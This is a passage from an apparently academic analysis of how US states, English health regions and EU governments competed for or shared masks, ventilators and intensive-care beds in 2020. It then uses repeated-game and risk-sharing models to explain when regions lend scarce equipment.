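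| Buyer | Item | Price paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, spring average | N95 mask | $3 (about $0.50 before the pandemic) | Associated Press |
| Washington State, early | N95 mask | $3 or less | Los Angeles Times |
| Louisiana, mid-March | N95 mask | $11.49 | Associated Press |
| Mississippi | KN95 mask (a similar Chinese standard) | $6.50 | Los Angeles Times |
| New York | Mask | up to $7.50 (about a fifteenth of that normally) | ProPublica |
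| New York | Glove | $0.20 (under $0.05 normally) | ProPublica |
| New York | Portable X-ray machine | $248,841 ($30,000 to $80,000 normally) | ProPublica |

Some buyers paid higher prices, while others got no supplies. Houston's mayor authorised a bid of $4 a mask, but the city lost. It then tried to combine its orders with those of nearby cities, counties and medical centres, but the big manufacturers were focusing on states that wanted hundreds of millions of masks. Houston eventually bought 10,000 KN95s at $5.50 each.

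These prices do not show how much of the rise came from competition between states. Hospitals and governments all over the world were buying, and one New Jersey supplier said that some Chinese products cost 15 to 20 times more than before. A single American buyer would also have paid far more than 50 cents. The best evidence that interstate bidding raised prices comes from Steven Haynes, a Dallas dealer who sold masks to three states. He told the Los Angeles Times that New York bought at any price and that afterwards "nobody wanted to sell below the New York benchmark".

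Bidding can also send supplies where they are most needed. New York paid high prices because its hospitals were filling up, and a state with few cases should have dropped out of the auction. But a rich state with few cases can outbid a poor state with many, and a state that fears its own wave will bid for masks it doesn't yet need.

### Smoothing orders in England

*Game theory to enhance stock management of Personal Protective Equipment* (Abedrabboh, Pilz and colleagues, 2021) models the seven regions of the National Health Service in England as players that cannot outbid each other because one central body supplies them all. Each day, each region decides how many kits of protective equipment to order and how many to add to or take from its store, aiming to keep its own bill low. The central body fills every order and charges every region the same price per kit, *aQ* + *b*, where *Q* is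 the total number of kits the regions order that day.

Because the price rises with the size of the daily order, regions can save money by buying extra on quiet days. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the regions need 10 kits one day and 30 the next, ordering each day's kits on the day costs 100 + 900 = 1,000. Ordering 20 on both days and storing 10 overnight costs 400 + 400 = 800, and the largest daily order falls by a third, from 30 to 20.

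The reward for stockpiling is smaller than it should be. When regions order *Q* kits in a day, each kit costs *aQ* + *b*, so an extra kit raises the price of every kit by *a*. A region that orders *q* kits counts that rise only on its own kits. The extra kit costs the region *aQ* + *b* + *aq* but costs all the regions together 2*aQ* + *b*. A region with a seventh of the orders ignores six-sevenths of what the price rise costs. American states bidding for masks also ignored what their bids cost one another.

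Abedrabboh and colleagues estimated each region's demand from its number of COVID-19 patients in hospital and added an imagined second wave. If the regions had started stockpiling on 11 March 2020 in their existing storerooms, the total cost would have been 9% lower than if they had ordered each day's needs as they arose. Starting on 7 February with ten times the space would have saved 38%. Neither buying early nor adding space achieved much alone. For a second wave peaking in mid-November, 15 times the usual space lowered the peak in daily orders and made them almost steady, and more space than that barely helped.

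The percentages depend on rough guesses. The researchers estimated storage space from the experience of co-authors who had worked in hospitals, and the model assumes that regions know their future demand exactly. It also leaves out other countries. The WHO was warning of shortages of protective equipment on 7 February, the earlier of the two starting dates. English regions that filled enormous storerooms that month would have been competing with countries already facing outbreaks, so a saving for England could have caused losses elsewhere.

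### Whether high prices bring new supply

The usual defence of high prices is that they attract new producers. A car maker has no reason to make masks at 50 cents each, but BYD, a Chinese manufacturer of electric vehicles that had never sold a mask before the pandemic, started making them when the price was higher. Between mid-March and early June 2020 it sold American states $930 million worth of masks and sanitiser, and California paid it $3.30 for each N95. By June state officials saw mask prices falling as production grew.

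In the bidding example, North and South each gain $2.5 million if both bid $1. If both bid $3, they gain as much only if the higher price raises the supply by two-thirds, from 1 million masks to about 1.67 million. Regions that care only about saving lives would welcome any increase in supply, whatever it costs, as long as the money doesn't come from other care.

The defence of high prices is weakest in the first weeks, when hospitals need masks most and new factories are not yet running. Some of the highest prices also paid for no new production. The firm that sold Louisiana masks at $11.49 each had bought its competitors' remaining expensive stock and added a couple of dollars per mask. BYD entered the market for far less than $11.49 a mask.

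New producers also need to expect demand to last. States cancelled orders that missed tight delivery deadlines or failed their specifications, and some suppliers lost millions as a result, according to the longer version of the Associated Press analysis in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. American manufacturers of protective equipment expanded rapidly, then crashed when demand faded. Firms that remember this will ask for higher prices next time or stay out of the market.

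A region can sign a guaranteed order before an epidemic, which can bring in a producer without an auction. New York City's health commissioner said in 2023 that the city would concentrate on better supply contracts for emergencies instead of "a static stockpile of commodities". But if a factory has promised the same emergency output to several regions, each will have bought too little, as hospitals do when they count on the same cache.

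## What European countries and American states did in 2020

At the start of 2020, several European countries' reserves of medical supplies existed "mostly on paper", according to *Europe said it was pandemic-ready. Pride was its downfall*. Planners had relied on just-in-time contracts with manufacturers in China and had overlooked the risk that a pandemic would cut off deliveries. Other governments had run down their mask stockpiles. France held 1.7 billion masks in 2011 but only 117 million in early 2020. Belgium destroyed 38 million in 2017 and never replaced them, according to a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation published by Quartz.

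The European Commission, the EU's executive, chairs the Health Security Committee, where national health officials exchange information but cannot take binding decisions. On 27 January the officials reported strong preparedness, with some gaps, and no need for more protective equipment, according to a review by the European Court of Auditors. Four days later, four unnamed states warned that they might need some if the virus spread in Europe. *'Things under control'* (Guarascio, 2020) quotes a Commission official who described the situation in those words on 5 February.

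### Supplies for China in February

A country overwhelmed by a disaster can ask for help through the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism. The Commission's emergency centre passes the request to every participating country, and each decides whether to offer anything. Countries outside the EU can ask too, and in February 2020 EU members sent China about 56 tonnes of protective clothing, disinfectant and masks. Europe Direct's *Coronavirus* lists nine donors: France, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Estonia, Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovenia. Twelve tonnes left at the start of the month. Italy sent 1.5 tonnes on 14 February, France sent 20 tonnes on 19 February, and the last 25 tonnes left Vienna on 23 February.

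Even a selfish region can have a reason to make such a gift, since in the influenza models a region benefits from helping at the source before the virus reaches it. A Commission spokesperson later gave that reason, telling the Bureau that epidemics need containing at the epicentre as early as possible. But the virus was already spreading in northern Italy, and equipment was scarce. On 18 February, five days before the flight left Vienna, Osamah Hamouda of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, told experts from across Europe that the market for protective equipment was "empty".

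The gift was too small to have caused Italy's shortage. Guarascio put the needs of Italy's medical workers at 90 million masks a month, or 3 million a day. Even if all 56 tonnes had been surgical masks weighing about four grams each, that would have been 14 million masks, less than five days' supply. The flights matter more as evidence of how governments judged their own risk.

### Italy's request and the export limits

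By 26 February the virus had killed 11 people in Italy. The Italian government asked for masks through the Civil Protection Mechanism, and the European Commission passed the request on to member states, but none offered any. Janez Lenarčič, the commissioner for crisis management, said later that the real state of Europe's supplies became clear only "when there was no response".

The same mechanism had worked well two years earlier. Braw (2020), in *The EU Is Abandoning Italy in Its Hour of Need*, recalls that when forest fires spread across Sweden in 2018, Poland sent more than 130 firefighters and over 40 fire engines, and Italy sent two aircraft during its own fire season. However, few European countries were fighting large fires that summer, and a fire in Sweden gave Poland no reason to expect one at home the following week.

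Within a week of Italy's request, governments were also stopping private sales. On 3 March President Emmanuel Macron requisitioned France's stocks and production of protective masks. On 4 March Germany restricted exports of protective equipment, including masks and gloves, and the Czech Republic stopped exports of disinfectant. In all, 15 member states limited the movement of equipment or drugs inside the EU during the outbreak, and border officials stopped lorries carrying masks and gowns.

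Health ministers argued about export restrictions in Brussels on 6 March. Medical Xpress' *EU ministers urge members to share anti-virus gear* (2020) reports that Belgium's Maggie De Block said blocking exports was "not in the spirit of the EU" and that the Dutch minister also appealed for solidarity. Neither country set a good example. Belgium had not replaced its masks, so it depended on its neighbours' stocks, and both governments were buying up the ingredients of key drugs for their own hospitals, which left manufacturers elsewhere short.

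The German minister, Jens Spahn, replied that Germany, France and Italy had to act differently because their outbreaks were larger and had started earlier than the others. He said the German rule was not strictly a ban, because producers could apply for a licence to export. The Washington Examiner's *Amid pandemic, Italy finds that EU stands for 'Europeans Useless'* (2020) also quotes him arguing that masks were going to whoever paid most, not to where people needed them. The French minister, Olivier Véran, described soaring prices and resale on a grey market. Buyers did bid against each other in this way, as American states did, and a government can reasonably want to stop it. But a national export limit blocks sales to Italian hospitals as effectively as it blocks sales to speculators.

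Italy's first help came from outside the EU. Late on 12 March a Chinese aircraft landed in Rome with nine medical experts and 31 tonnes of supplies, two days after China's foreign minister promised help by telephone. Italy's foreign minister, Luigi Di Maio, streamed a video of the arrival on Facebook to show Italians "the first help that has arrived" (The Irish Times, *Italians look at aid from China and a series of slights*).

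### How the limits ended, and what reached Italy

On 15 March the European Commission introduced a six-week scheme under which companies needed a national permit to export protective equipment out of the EU. According to Beaucillon (2020), *International and European Emergency Assistance to EU Member States*, Germany and France decided the same day to let masks and gowns go to Italy, after Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, intervened.

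The permit scheme answered the two governments' main argument. Once every member controlled what left the EU, a mask that a German firm sold to an Italian hospital was less likely to end up with a higher bidder on another continent. Lenarčič said the Commission had agreed to the scheme to placate governments that complained of people going round Europe with bags of cash. The controls soon loosened. Under the version that began on 26 April, exporters made more than 1,300 applications, of which 95% succeeded, and the scheme ended a month later. Inside the EU, some limits were still in force in July, most notably France's requisition, which officials considered proportionate.

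The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, apologised to Italy in early April. Paolo Gentiloni, the Italian commissioner for the economy, said the humiliation had lasted only a few days, according to Adnkronos. The French and German limits on exports to Italy lasted 11 or 12 days, and Italy waited 24 days for a large delivery from another member state. The table shows when some of the main deliveries arrived.

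| Date (2020) | From | What arrived | Days after Italy's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | China | Nine medical experts, 31 tonnes of supplies | 15 |
| 21–22 March | Germany | 7 tonnes of equipment, including ventilators | 24 |
| 29 March | Czech Republic | 10,000 protective suits | 32 |
| 30 March | Albania | 30 doctors and nurses | 33 |
| About 6 April | China, through the EU | 2 million surgical masks, 200,000 N95 masks, 50,000 test kits | 40 |
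| 25 April | EU reserve | First masks | 59 |

Beaucillon compiled most of these dates from NATO reports and the press and warns that the data are incomplete. One NATO report counted 300 German ventilators, but some of them may have gone to Spain. The list also leaves out gifts without a clear date, such as the million masks and 20,000 suits from France listed in the European Commission's *Coronavirus*, a running tally of aid between members. Almost all of this help went directly from one government to another. Beaucillon found only one delivery to Italy through the EU's own mechanism by 9 April. It contained 3,360 litres of Austrian disinfectant, though a team of Romanian and Norwegian doctors and nurses also came through the mechanism.

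On 19 March the European Commission extended rescEU, a disaster reserve created in 2019, to medical equipment and offered to pay the full cost for countries that would buy and store it. Romania and Germany were the first hosts. Agence Europe's *Covid-19, rescEU's medical equipment stockpile, has delivered its first masks to Italy* dates the first delivery to 25 April. By early May the reserve had sent a total of about 330,000 masks to Italy, Spain and Croatia. By some estimates Europe needed 10 million masks a day in April, so this was less than an hour's supply.

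Joint purchasing was slower still. The Commission first suggested in mid-January that governments buy protective equipment together, but they took until the end of February to agree on a tender. That tender attracted no offers, and the first masks under the scheme arrived on 8 June. Walter Ricciardi, an adviser to Italy's health ministry, told the Guardian that Italy got its ventilators only "when our acute situation was over" (reprinted in Taipei Times, 2020).

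### Patients who crossed borders

Some countries took in patients from their neighbours even while masks were held up at borders. On the night of 23 March the first two of six intensive-care patients from Lombardy reached Leipzig's university hospital, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *How Germany is helping Europe in the Covid19 crisis*. Germany took 232 patients between 21 March and 12 April, its foreign ministry told CNN (2020). Of these, 130 came from France, 58 from the Netherlands (46 by the Commission's count) and 44 from Italy. Germany paid for their treatment, which cost about €20 million for just over 200 patients, or nearly €100,000 each, according to the Jakarta Post's *Germany to cover costs of foreign virus patients* (2020). Luxembourg took at least 11 French patients, and Austria took 11 from Italy and three from France.

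France moved far more patients within its own borders than it sent to Germany. Between 13 March and 10 April it evacuated 661 people from 70 overcrowded intensive-care units, mostly in the east and around Paris. *High-speed trains versus air transport vectors for mass transfers* (Thipayamaskomon, Grimaud and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten high-speed trains carried 202 of them and aircraft took another 269 to hospitals in France. At least 471 therefore stayed in the country, over three times as many as went to Germany, although German hospitals were much closer to Alsace than those on France's Atlantic side.

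Moving patients avoids two of the obstacles to lending ventilators. The receiving hospital keeps its machines, so it doesn't have to trust anyone to return them, and the patients go where there are nurses. But it gives up a bed for as long as each patient needs it. In the French study, the median stay in the receiving unit was 14 days for patients who came by train and 20 for those who came by air. A hospital can also stop after any patient, which limits the harm from a wrong forecast. According to *Solidarity in times of the Corona virus*, one German hospital with 14 ventilation beds began by accepting two people from Strasbourg.

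French doctors moved only stable patients who weighed less than 100 kilograms and whose relatives consented. Each train carriage carried six patients and needed two doctors and four nurses, at a time when France was short of both. Of the 293 patients in the study, 18 (about 6%) died within 28 days of the move. That rate is low for people on ventilators, partly because of how the doctors selected patients, and the study did not compare them with patients who stayed behind.

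Transfers also depended on earlier contacts between hospitals. Dutch patients went to Germany because hospitals in Maastricht and Enschede already worked with nearby German hospitals and could arrange transfers directly, according to *Impacts and Lessons Learned of the First Three COVID-19 Waves*, a study of the region where Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands meet. Belgium accepted no foreign patients in the first two waves, but Germany still treated 23 patients from the Belgian province of Liège.

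Germany had intensive-care beds to spare in the spring of 2020. In the third week of April, 12,665 of its 30,058 beds were free, according to BuzzFeed News' *Germany Is Treating More Than 200 Critically Ill Coronavirus Patients*. Germany's own COVID-19 patients in intensive care reached their spring peak of roughly 2,900 at about the same time. The 232 foreign patients would have filled fewer than 2% of the free beds. In hindsight, *L* in the lending condition was close to zero, so almost any concern for neighbours was enough to justify lending. But the German states that offered beds in late March did not know this, and the EU's disease agency was forecasting that by mid-April no country would have enough intensive-care beds. The early offers therefore took some courage, though the small number of patients made them easier.

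Germany's free beds do not prove that it was hoarding, because it was not turning patients away. Its health minister, Jens Spahn, said it could take more. France declined a Czech offer of beds because its own hospitals had gained capacity, and Spain had apparently not taken up a German offer. Many of the patients who most needed a bed were also too ill to travel.

### Ventilators from the American west

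American states mostly moved ventilators rather than patients. Three western states gave up more than 1,000 ventilators over three days, just after Governor Cuomo had ordered hospitals in upstate New York to give up theirs.

| State | Announced (2020) | Ventilators | The state's own epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 4 April | 140 to New York | Approaching a low spring peak |
| Washington | 5 April | More than 400 returned to the federal reserve | Around its spring peak |
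| California | 6 April | 500 lent to the federal reserve | Expecting a peak in May; cases in fact peaked in July and August |

The ventilators Washington returned were federal, so its hospitals gave up none of their own. Only California lent ventilators while fully expecting a large wave of its own. But its hospitals had just enlarged their stock, and the 500 ventilators it lent were only about one in 15 of those idle, while Cuomo wanted one in five of the idle ventilators in upstate New York. California's wave came two to three months later than its officials had forecast, long after New York's need had passed.

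Isla Globus-Harris, the Colgate economist who warned that federal seizures would encourage hiding, thought the returns showed "a lot of potential" for a formal system of sharing, according to Colgate University. They show that machines can move quickly, though of the three states only California still expected its worst days to come. But 1,000 machines would have covered only about 6% of the 17,200-machine shortage on the worst day of the revised severe scenario by Mehrotra and colleagues. New York was lucky to need far fewer machines than forecast.

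On 15 April, days after its hospitals reached their peak, New York promised to lend 100 ventilators to Michigan and 50 to Maryland.

### Hoarding, shortage, ignorance or law

Lenarčič described European countries' failure to answer Italy's request as "not so much a lack of solidarity, but a lack of equipment", while he called their export limits "selfish measures". The evidence mostly supports this distinction, though shortages do not fully explain the failure to respond.

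When Italy asked for help, European governments had some equipment, but not enough for the wave they now expected. Countries with a handful of cases offered no help, just like those with hundreds, and the Commission's joint tender found no sellers, as one would expect in a general shortage. By late March the Commission estimated that Europe needed ten times the usual supply. Still, the plane carrying 25 tonnes to China had left Vienna only three days before Italy asked, and an export limit makes sense only for a country that has something to export.

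A mask worn in Lombardy in early March protected a nurse who was already treating infected patients, so expecting a wave later was not by itself a good reason for a country to keep its masks. France is the clearest case, because the size of its stock is public. If France needed masks at the Italian rate of 3 million a day, its 117 million would last 39 days. Sending Italy a tenth of them would have covered Italy's need for about four days and shortened France's reserve by the same amount, leaving France several weeks to buy more. France ordered over a billion masks in late March. Keeping every mask in the first days of March therefore looks like hoarding, even if keeping most of them was prudent. The loss to Italy was modest, however, because four days of masks would not have ended its shortage.

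It is harder to judge whether smaller countries were hoarding. Braw points out that on 14 March Italy had 21,157 cases while Poland had 93, Bulgaria 37 and Hungary 25, and that none of the three had sent anything. Those counts show who needed masks that day but are a poor guide to who would need them later. If cases double every three days, 25 become more than 25,000 in a month. Judging whether Hungary's refusal was hoarding would require knowing how many masks it had and when it could expect more, and no public record gives either. Hungary later sent more than 1.7 million masks to other countries, but by then it had seen that its first wave would be mild.

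An anonymous EU official told the Bureau that equipment on its way to other member states had been "very simply stolen" after it arrived at ports in Germany and France, but gave no quantities. If the account is right, governments were taking equipment their neighbours had bought as well as refusing to share their own.

There are many signs that governments did not know what they had in stock, both in their failure to answer questions and in decisions that made no sense given the true figures. In late January the ministries said that they needed nothing. When the Commission formally asked in February what equipment they required, they took two weeks to answer and missed several deadlines. The health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, kept asking for figures on stockpiles and intensive-care capacity but, according to Lenarčič, never received the full data. Sending masks to China while the European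 market was empty is also easier to understand if nobody had added up what was left.

Some of this ignorance may have been feigned. When the Commission surveyed governments from April onwards about equipment shortages, many took part only on condition that their answers were anonymous and confidential. This suggests that some knew what they had, since a ministry that does not know its stock has no need for anonymity. They may have feared that a neighbour would ask for their surplus, or that voters would find out there was none. The same fear could also explain the confident answers in January, when admitting to an empty warehouse would have been embarrassing and hiding it had no immediate consequences.

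The Commission had no power to make anyone help Italy. EU law limits it to supporting and coordinating national action on civil protection, and Beaucillon notes that countries were free to ignore the Civil Protection Mechanism altogether. But the mechanism was just as voluntary in 2018, when 20 aircraft and hundreds of firefighters went to Sweden. Weak legal powers therefore explain why nobody could overrule the refusals, but not why governments refused.

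The export limits are the better test of legal power, because the EU has much stronger rules on trade between its members than on health. Governments had to notify the Commission of any restriction and show that it was proportionate. France and Germany eased their limits for Italy within two weeks, which suggests that the rules helped. The law still left room for selfishness, since France could defend its requisition as proportionate. In New York State, upstate hospitals resisted Governor Cuomo's orders even though he had the authority to give them.

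### What set the sharing in motion

Governments may have gone from refusing to lend equipment to lending it because their incentives changed, they acquired more equipment, or their own peaks had passed. The dates help distinguish these explanations.

The second and third explanations don't fit the timing, because the export limits ended too early. On 15 March France and Germany were both still weeks from their peaks, and masks were no less scarce. But refusing to export them had become more damaging to both governments. Italy's ambassador to the EU, Maurizio Massari, had publicly rebuked the other members on 10 March, and the Chinese aircraft landed two days later, with international press coverage. The Commission was also pressing both governments and offering them the permit scheme. Each of these changed the two governments' payoffs without increasing the supply of masks, though it isn't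 possible to say which mattered most.

Having passed its own peak helps explain China's aid more than that of any European lender in March. China received European supplies in February, when its epidemic was at its worst, and sent supplies to Italy once new infections at home had fallen. Germany took its first foreign patients about four weeks before its intensive-care wards were fullest. California also lent well before its peak. Oregon and Washington came closer to lending after their peaks, although a better forecast seems to have prompted them. New York lent after its peak, in mid-April.

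Increased supply explains most of the mask sharing. The large gifts came in late March and April, after China's factories had resumed exporting and European firms had begun to convert their production lines. By June the industry expected Europe's output of surgical masks to grow twentyfold by November, to 1.5 billion a month. The first deliveries from the EU reserve and from joint purchasing also had to wait until suppliers had masks to sell. Supply mattered for ventilators too, since California bought and repaired thousands before it lent any.

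Czechia was barely affected in the spring but badly hit in October, when it asked for 150 ventilators through the Civil Protection Mechanism, which had failed Italy. It received all of them, 105 from the Netherlands, 30 from the EU reserve and 15 from Austria. The Netherlands and Austria sent theirs while their own waves were still growing. The Netherlands had sent patients to Germany only six months earlier. But ventilators were no longer scarce, because governments had spent the spring ordering them. The Netherlands could now give up 105 without expecting to need them.

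## Lending between equals: reciprocity and trust

The Netherlands sent Czechia 105 ventilators in October 2020, though nobody could order it to. Ventilators were plentiful by then, so the decision was easy. But a region may choose to lend even scarce machines, whether or not it cares about its neighbour, if it expects to need the same help later. Hume's two farmers fail to help each other because each thinks only of a single harvest. Regions face repeated epidemics, and the fear of getting no help in the next one can be enough to make them lend in this one.

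### Repeating the game

Suppose North and South play their game repeatedly with the same numbers, so that in each round a loan saves 30 lives in the borrowing region and the lender loses an expected 3. Each region lends until the other refuses once, and then never lends again.

Let δ be the weight a region puts on the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.5, a life saved next time counts half as much as one saved now, and a life saved the time after that counts a quarter. Sharing is worth 13.5 lives a round to each region. A spared region that refuses a request therefore saves 3 lives now and forfeits

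13.5δ + 13.5δ² + 13.5δ³ + … = 13.5 × δ/(1 − δ)

Lending is better if this sum is at least 3, which requires a δ of about 0.18 or more. At a δ of 0.5, the region would give up 13.5 lives to save 3 by refusing to lend.

The threat to stop lending for good is hard to believe, because after a refusal both regions would be better off resuming lending. A milder threat works almost as well. If the regions stop lending for only one round after a refusal, the region that refused loses 13.5δ, and the threat sustains lending if δ is at least 0.22.

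Riskier loans need more patience. Let *c* be the lender's expected loss, which is *prL* in the lending condition. Each region then gains (*B* − *c*)/2 a round from sharing, and lending holds if

δ ≥ 2*c*/(*B* + *c*)

With *B* and *L* both at 30, the threshold rises quickly:

| The loan | *c* | Smallest δ that sustains lending |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a wave at home, even chance of late return | 3 | 0.18 |
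| 20% chance of a wave, machines never back in time | 6 | 0.33 |
| 50% chance of a wave, machines never back in time | 15 | 0.67 |
| 90% chance of a wave, machines never back in time | 27 | 0.95 |

The last row is close to how hospitals around Buffalo saw Cuomo's order. Its threshold of 0.95 applies if every future loan is just as dangerous. If later loans are like the one in the first row, the threshold for this one dangerous loan falls to 0.67, which is still high.

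### Rare epidemics and simultaneous waves

Years may pass between one pandemic and the next. If a pandemic has a chance *q* of arriving in any year, and a region discounts future lives at a rate ρ a year, the average weight on the next pandemic is

δ = *q*/(*q* + ρ)

If the chance is one in 30 a year, a region that discounts at 5% a year has a δ of 0.4, which is enough for the two safer loans in the table to hold. At 20%, the rate at which Country A kept all its vaccine in the model by Freedman and colleagues, δ is 0.14 and no loan in the table holds. The safest loan holds only if the region discounts at less than 15% a year, and the limit falls to about 7% if the machines never return in time. A leader who expects to leave office within a few years and cares little about what happens afterwards probably discounts at more than 15%.

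Waves of the same pandemic come only months apart, so δ can be much higher between them. But reciprocity can sustain lending only if another wave always remains possible. If both regions know in advance which wave will be last, the spared one has no reason to lend in that wave. Refusing in the wave before would therefore not lose it any future help, so it has no reason to lend then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier wave.

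Simultaneous waves do more damage because sharing helps nobody in a round when both regions are short. If that happens in a share *s* of rounds, future cooperation is worth only 13.5 × (1 − *s*) a round. With *s* at 0.8, the threshold for the safest loan rises from 0.18 to 0.53. A region in trouble also cannot always tell whether its partner has no spare machines or is hiding them. If it punishes every failure to help, a simultaneous wave will end the arrangement even though nobody cheated, but if it accepts every excuse, its partner can refuse without consequence.

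### Insurance without a contract

Economists developed the theory of such arrangements for villages where households help one another in bad years without enforceable contracts. In *Reciprocity without Commitment*, Coate and Ravallion (1993) modelled two self-interested households with independent incomes. They derived the best arrangement that repeated dealings can sustain and showed how it differs from full sharing.

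Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, gives an exact condition. Two households receive random shares of a fixed harvest each year, and each may pass some of its share to the other. A rule for sharing survives only if, in every year and for both households,

u(*c*) + *F* ≥ u(*y*) + *A*

Here *y* is the household's harvest, *c* is what it has left under the rule (not the expected loss above), and *u* is the value it gets from consuming a given amount. *F* is the discounted value of all later years if the rule continues, and *A* is their value if the household is on its own. North faces the same comparison, with lives in place of food. Kocherlakota proves that no punishment is harsher than ending all sharing, so if that threat cannot sustain a rule, no other threat can.

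In one of Kocherlakota's examples, a coin toss each year gives one household the whole harvest and the other nothing. Utility is the square root of the share a household consumes, and each year counts half as much as the year before. Equal sharing gives each household a utility of 0.71 a year, for a discounted total of 1.41. A lucky household that refuses to share gets 1 this year and an average of 0.5 a year from then on, for a total of 1.5, so equal sharing breaks down. But the lucky household is just willing to follow a rule under which it gives up only 36% of the harvest. That rule gives each household an average of 0.70 a year, almost as much as equal sharing.

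Regions can also save a lending arrangement by asking for less. In the earlier example, a region has 100 idle machines, with a 90% chance of needing the tenth at home and a 10% chance of needing the ninetieth. If lent machines come back in time in half of cases and need is equal on both sides, a promise to lend all 100 holds only if δ is about 0.4 or more. At a δ of 0.2, a promise to lend the 45 machines least likely to be needed still holds, and it delivers about half the net saving in lives that lending all 100 would. Impatient members may therefore keep a modest promise when they would break a promise to lend everything.

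*Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) shows that sufficiently patient partners end up sharing fully, while for less patient ones partial sharing is always best. Greater risk also makes sharing easier to sustain, because it makes going without insurance worse. But even very patient partners can't sustain every division of resources, because a partner who gets barely more from the arrangement than it would get alone will leave in its first good year. A region with large stocks and few outbreaks is in that position, so the others may have to offer it better than equal terms.

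Two of Kocherlakota's assumptions fit a village better than a pandemic. The first is that the total harvest never changes, so one household is rich whenever the other is poor. In Coate and Ravallion's model, incomes are independent, so both households can have a bad year at once, but a pandemic makes bad years more likely to coincide. Kocherlakota also assumes that each household sees what the other has, since it is hard to hide prosperity in a small village. But European health ministries kept information about their stocks from the Commission for months.

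### From temptation to trust

Repetition changes the kind of game North and South are in. Suppose δ is 0.5, each region adopts a policy of either lending until the other refuses or always keeping its machines, and each sees the other's policy after one round. The table adds up the lives over all rounds, with North's first.

| | South lends until refused | South always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| North lends until refused | 27, 27 | −1.5, 15 |
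| North always keeps | 15, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, North did better by keeping, whatever South did. Now it does better by lending if South lends (27 against 15) and by keeping if South keeps. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which both regions prefer that both lend, but each will lend only if it is confident enough that the other will. If North puts the chance that South lends at *x*, lending gives it 27*x* − 1.5(1 − *x*) and keeping gives it 15*x*, so lending is better if *x* is more than 1/9.

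That threshold is so low partly because North learns South's policy so quickly in the model. In practice, North learns it only when South is spared and has to answer a request, and North may lend several times before then. This delay doubles the threshold to 2/9. If δ is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises further, to 8/9, so regions that care little about the future need to be almost certain that the other will reciprocate.

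People fall short even when nobody is tempted to cheat, as in the number-picking experiment that Caparrós and Finus use. It is a weakest-link game, in which the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. Each of eight players picks a number from 1 to 7 and, under payoffs that Van Huyck and colleagues devised, earns

60 + 20 × (the lowest number anyone picks) − 10 × (the player's own number)

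A player who picks 1 therefore always earns 70, while a player who picks 7 earns between 10 and 130, depending on what the others pick. When Caparrós, Finus and two colleagues ran the experiment, the lowest number picked soon came close to 1.

Their explanation is that players expect small mistakes. In their model, every choice has some chance of happening, and errors are rarer when they lose more. A player who picks 7 instead of 6 gains 10 if all seven others pick 7 and loses 10 if even one does not. If each of the others has a 90% chance of picking 7, all seven do so only 48% of the time, so 6 is the better choice. Everyone else can make the same calculation, so 5 then looks better than 6, and so on down to 1. Even players who respond only weakly to losses pick 1 more than 99% of the time in the model.

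Mistakes matter less in small groups. With a single partner, choosing 7 is better than choosing 6 as long as the partner is more likely than not to choose 7. By this reasoning, two neighbouring regions should find it easier to start lending to each other than eight regions that must all trust one another.

### Treaties and payments

In a second version of the experiment, players could form a team before choosing. The team formed only if everyone who wanted to join confirmed their membership. Each member then proposed a number, and the whole team played the lowest proposal. A member of a team that includes everyone risks nothing by proposing 7, because that member will never have to play a higher number than the others. Players confirmed their teams 90% of the time, and the lowest numbers were typically between 4 and 7. Unanimity protected willing players from being let down in this experiment,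 although critics of international bodies often complain that it lets one member hold back the rest.

Heijmans and Moura's *Pandemic Policy in a Global Game* (2023) models a disease that can be controlled only if enough regions make an effort. Slight uncertainty about how many are needed can lead every region to give up, even though all would gain from control. As a safeguard, they propose that regions hand the decision to a common authority, with each handover taking effect only if a set share of the others do the same. A lending agreement could include the same condition, so that no region has to be the only lender. The agreement would still need an authority able to enforce the promise to lend once a request arrived.

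Unequal countries need payments as well as trust. An invented example in the spirit of Caparrós and Finus's theory shows why. A weak and a strong country each choose a level of virus control, and the lower level, *Q*, determines how well both are protected. Control at level *Q* costs each country *Q*²/2 and brings a benefit of 2*Q* to the weak country and 6*Q* to the strong one.

| | Weak country | Strong country | Total |
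|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty (*Q* = 2) | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Treaty without payment (*Q* = 4) | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Treaty, strong country pays 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

Without a treaty, the weak country stops at level 2, and the strong one gains nothing by going higher. The two countries together do best at level 4, but the weak country loses by moving there and will not sign. If the strong country pays it 4, each ends up 2 better off than without a treaty. Under Caparrós and Finus's general formula, every member receives what it would get by leaving plus a share of the surplus that the treaty creates.

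Such a treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving. Caparrós and Finus show that a treaty between the least careful country and any one more careful country is always self-enforcing, because both are worse off if either leaves. Larger treaties hold best when one or two countries want far more control than the rest and can pay the others to do more. They think this describes rich and poor countries worldwide better than it describes the EU, whose members would all choose fairly strict control anyway. The treaties most likely to hold also tend to produce the smallest total gains. Yang and colleagues likewise find that two countries that differ in how much they care about control may need to share the gains from cooperation, because otherwise one of them could end up worse off.

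### Does the weakest link apply to equipment?

Virus control is roughly a weakest-link game, since an outbreak in one careless country can restart the epidemic in the others. Equipment loans are different because they add up. When Oregon sent New York 140 ventilators, New York had 140 more, regardless of how many other states sent none. A player in a weakest-link game also gains nothing by giving less than everyone else, whereas a region the epidemic has spared protects its own people by keeping its machines while others lend. The experiments therefore show how easily trust collapses when players gain nothing by cheating, but they leave out the temptation to cheat, which is the main obstacle to a single loan.

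The weakest-link game, in which players choose a number from 1 to 7 and the lowest choice limits everyone's payoff, describes two parts of the lending problem better than the prisoner's dilemma does. First, a patient needs a ventilator, a bed and a nurse together, so the scarcest of the three limits how many patients a hospital can treat. Second, when regions lend repeatedly and value future help enough, they no longer gain by refusing a neighbour that would return the help. The remaining risk is helping a neighbour that will never help back, which is like choosing 7 when another player chooses 1.

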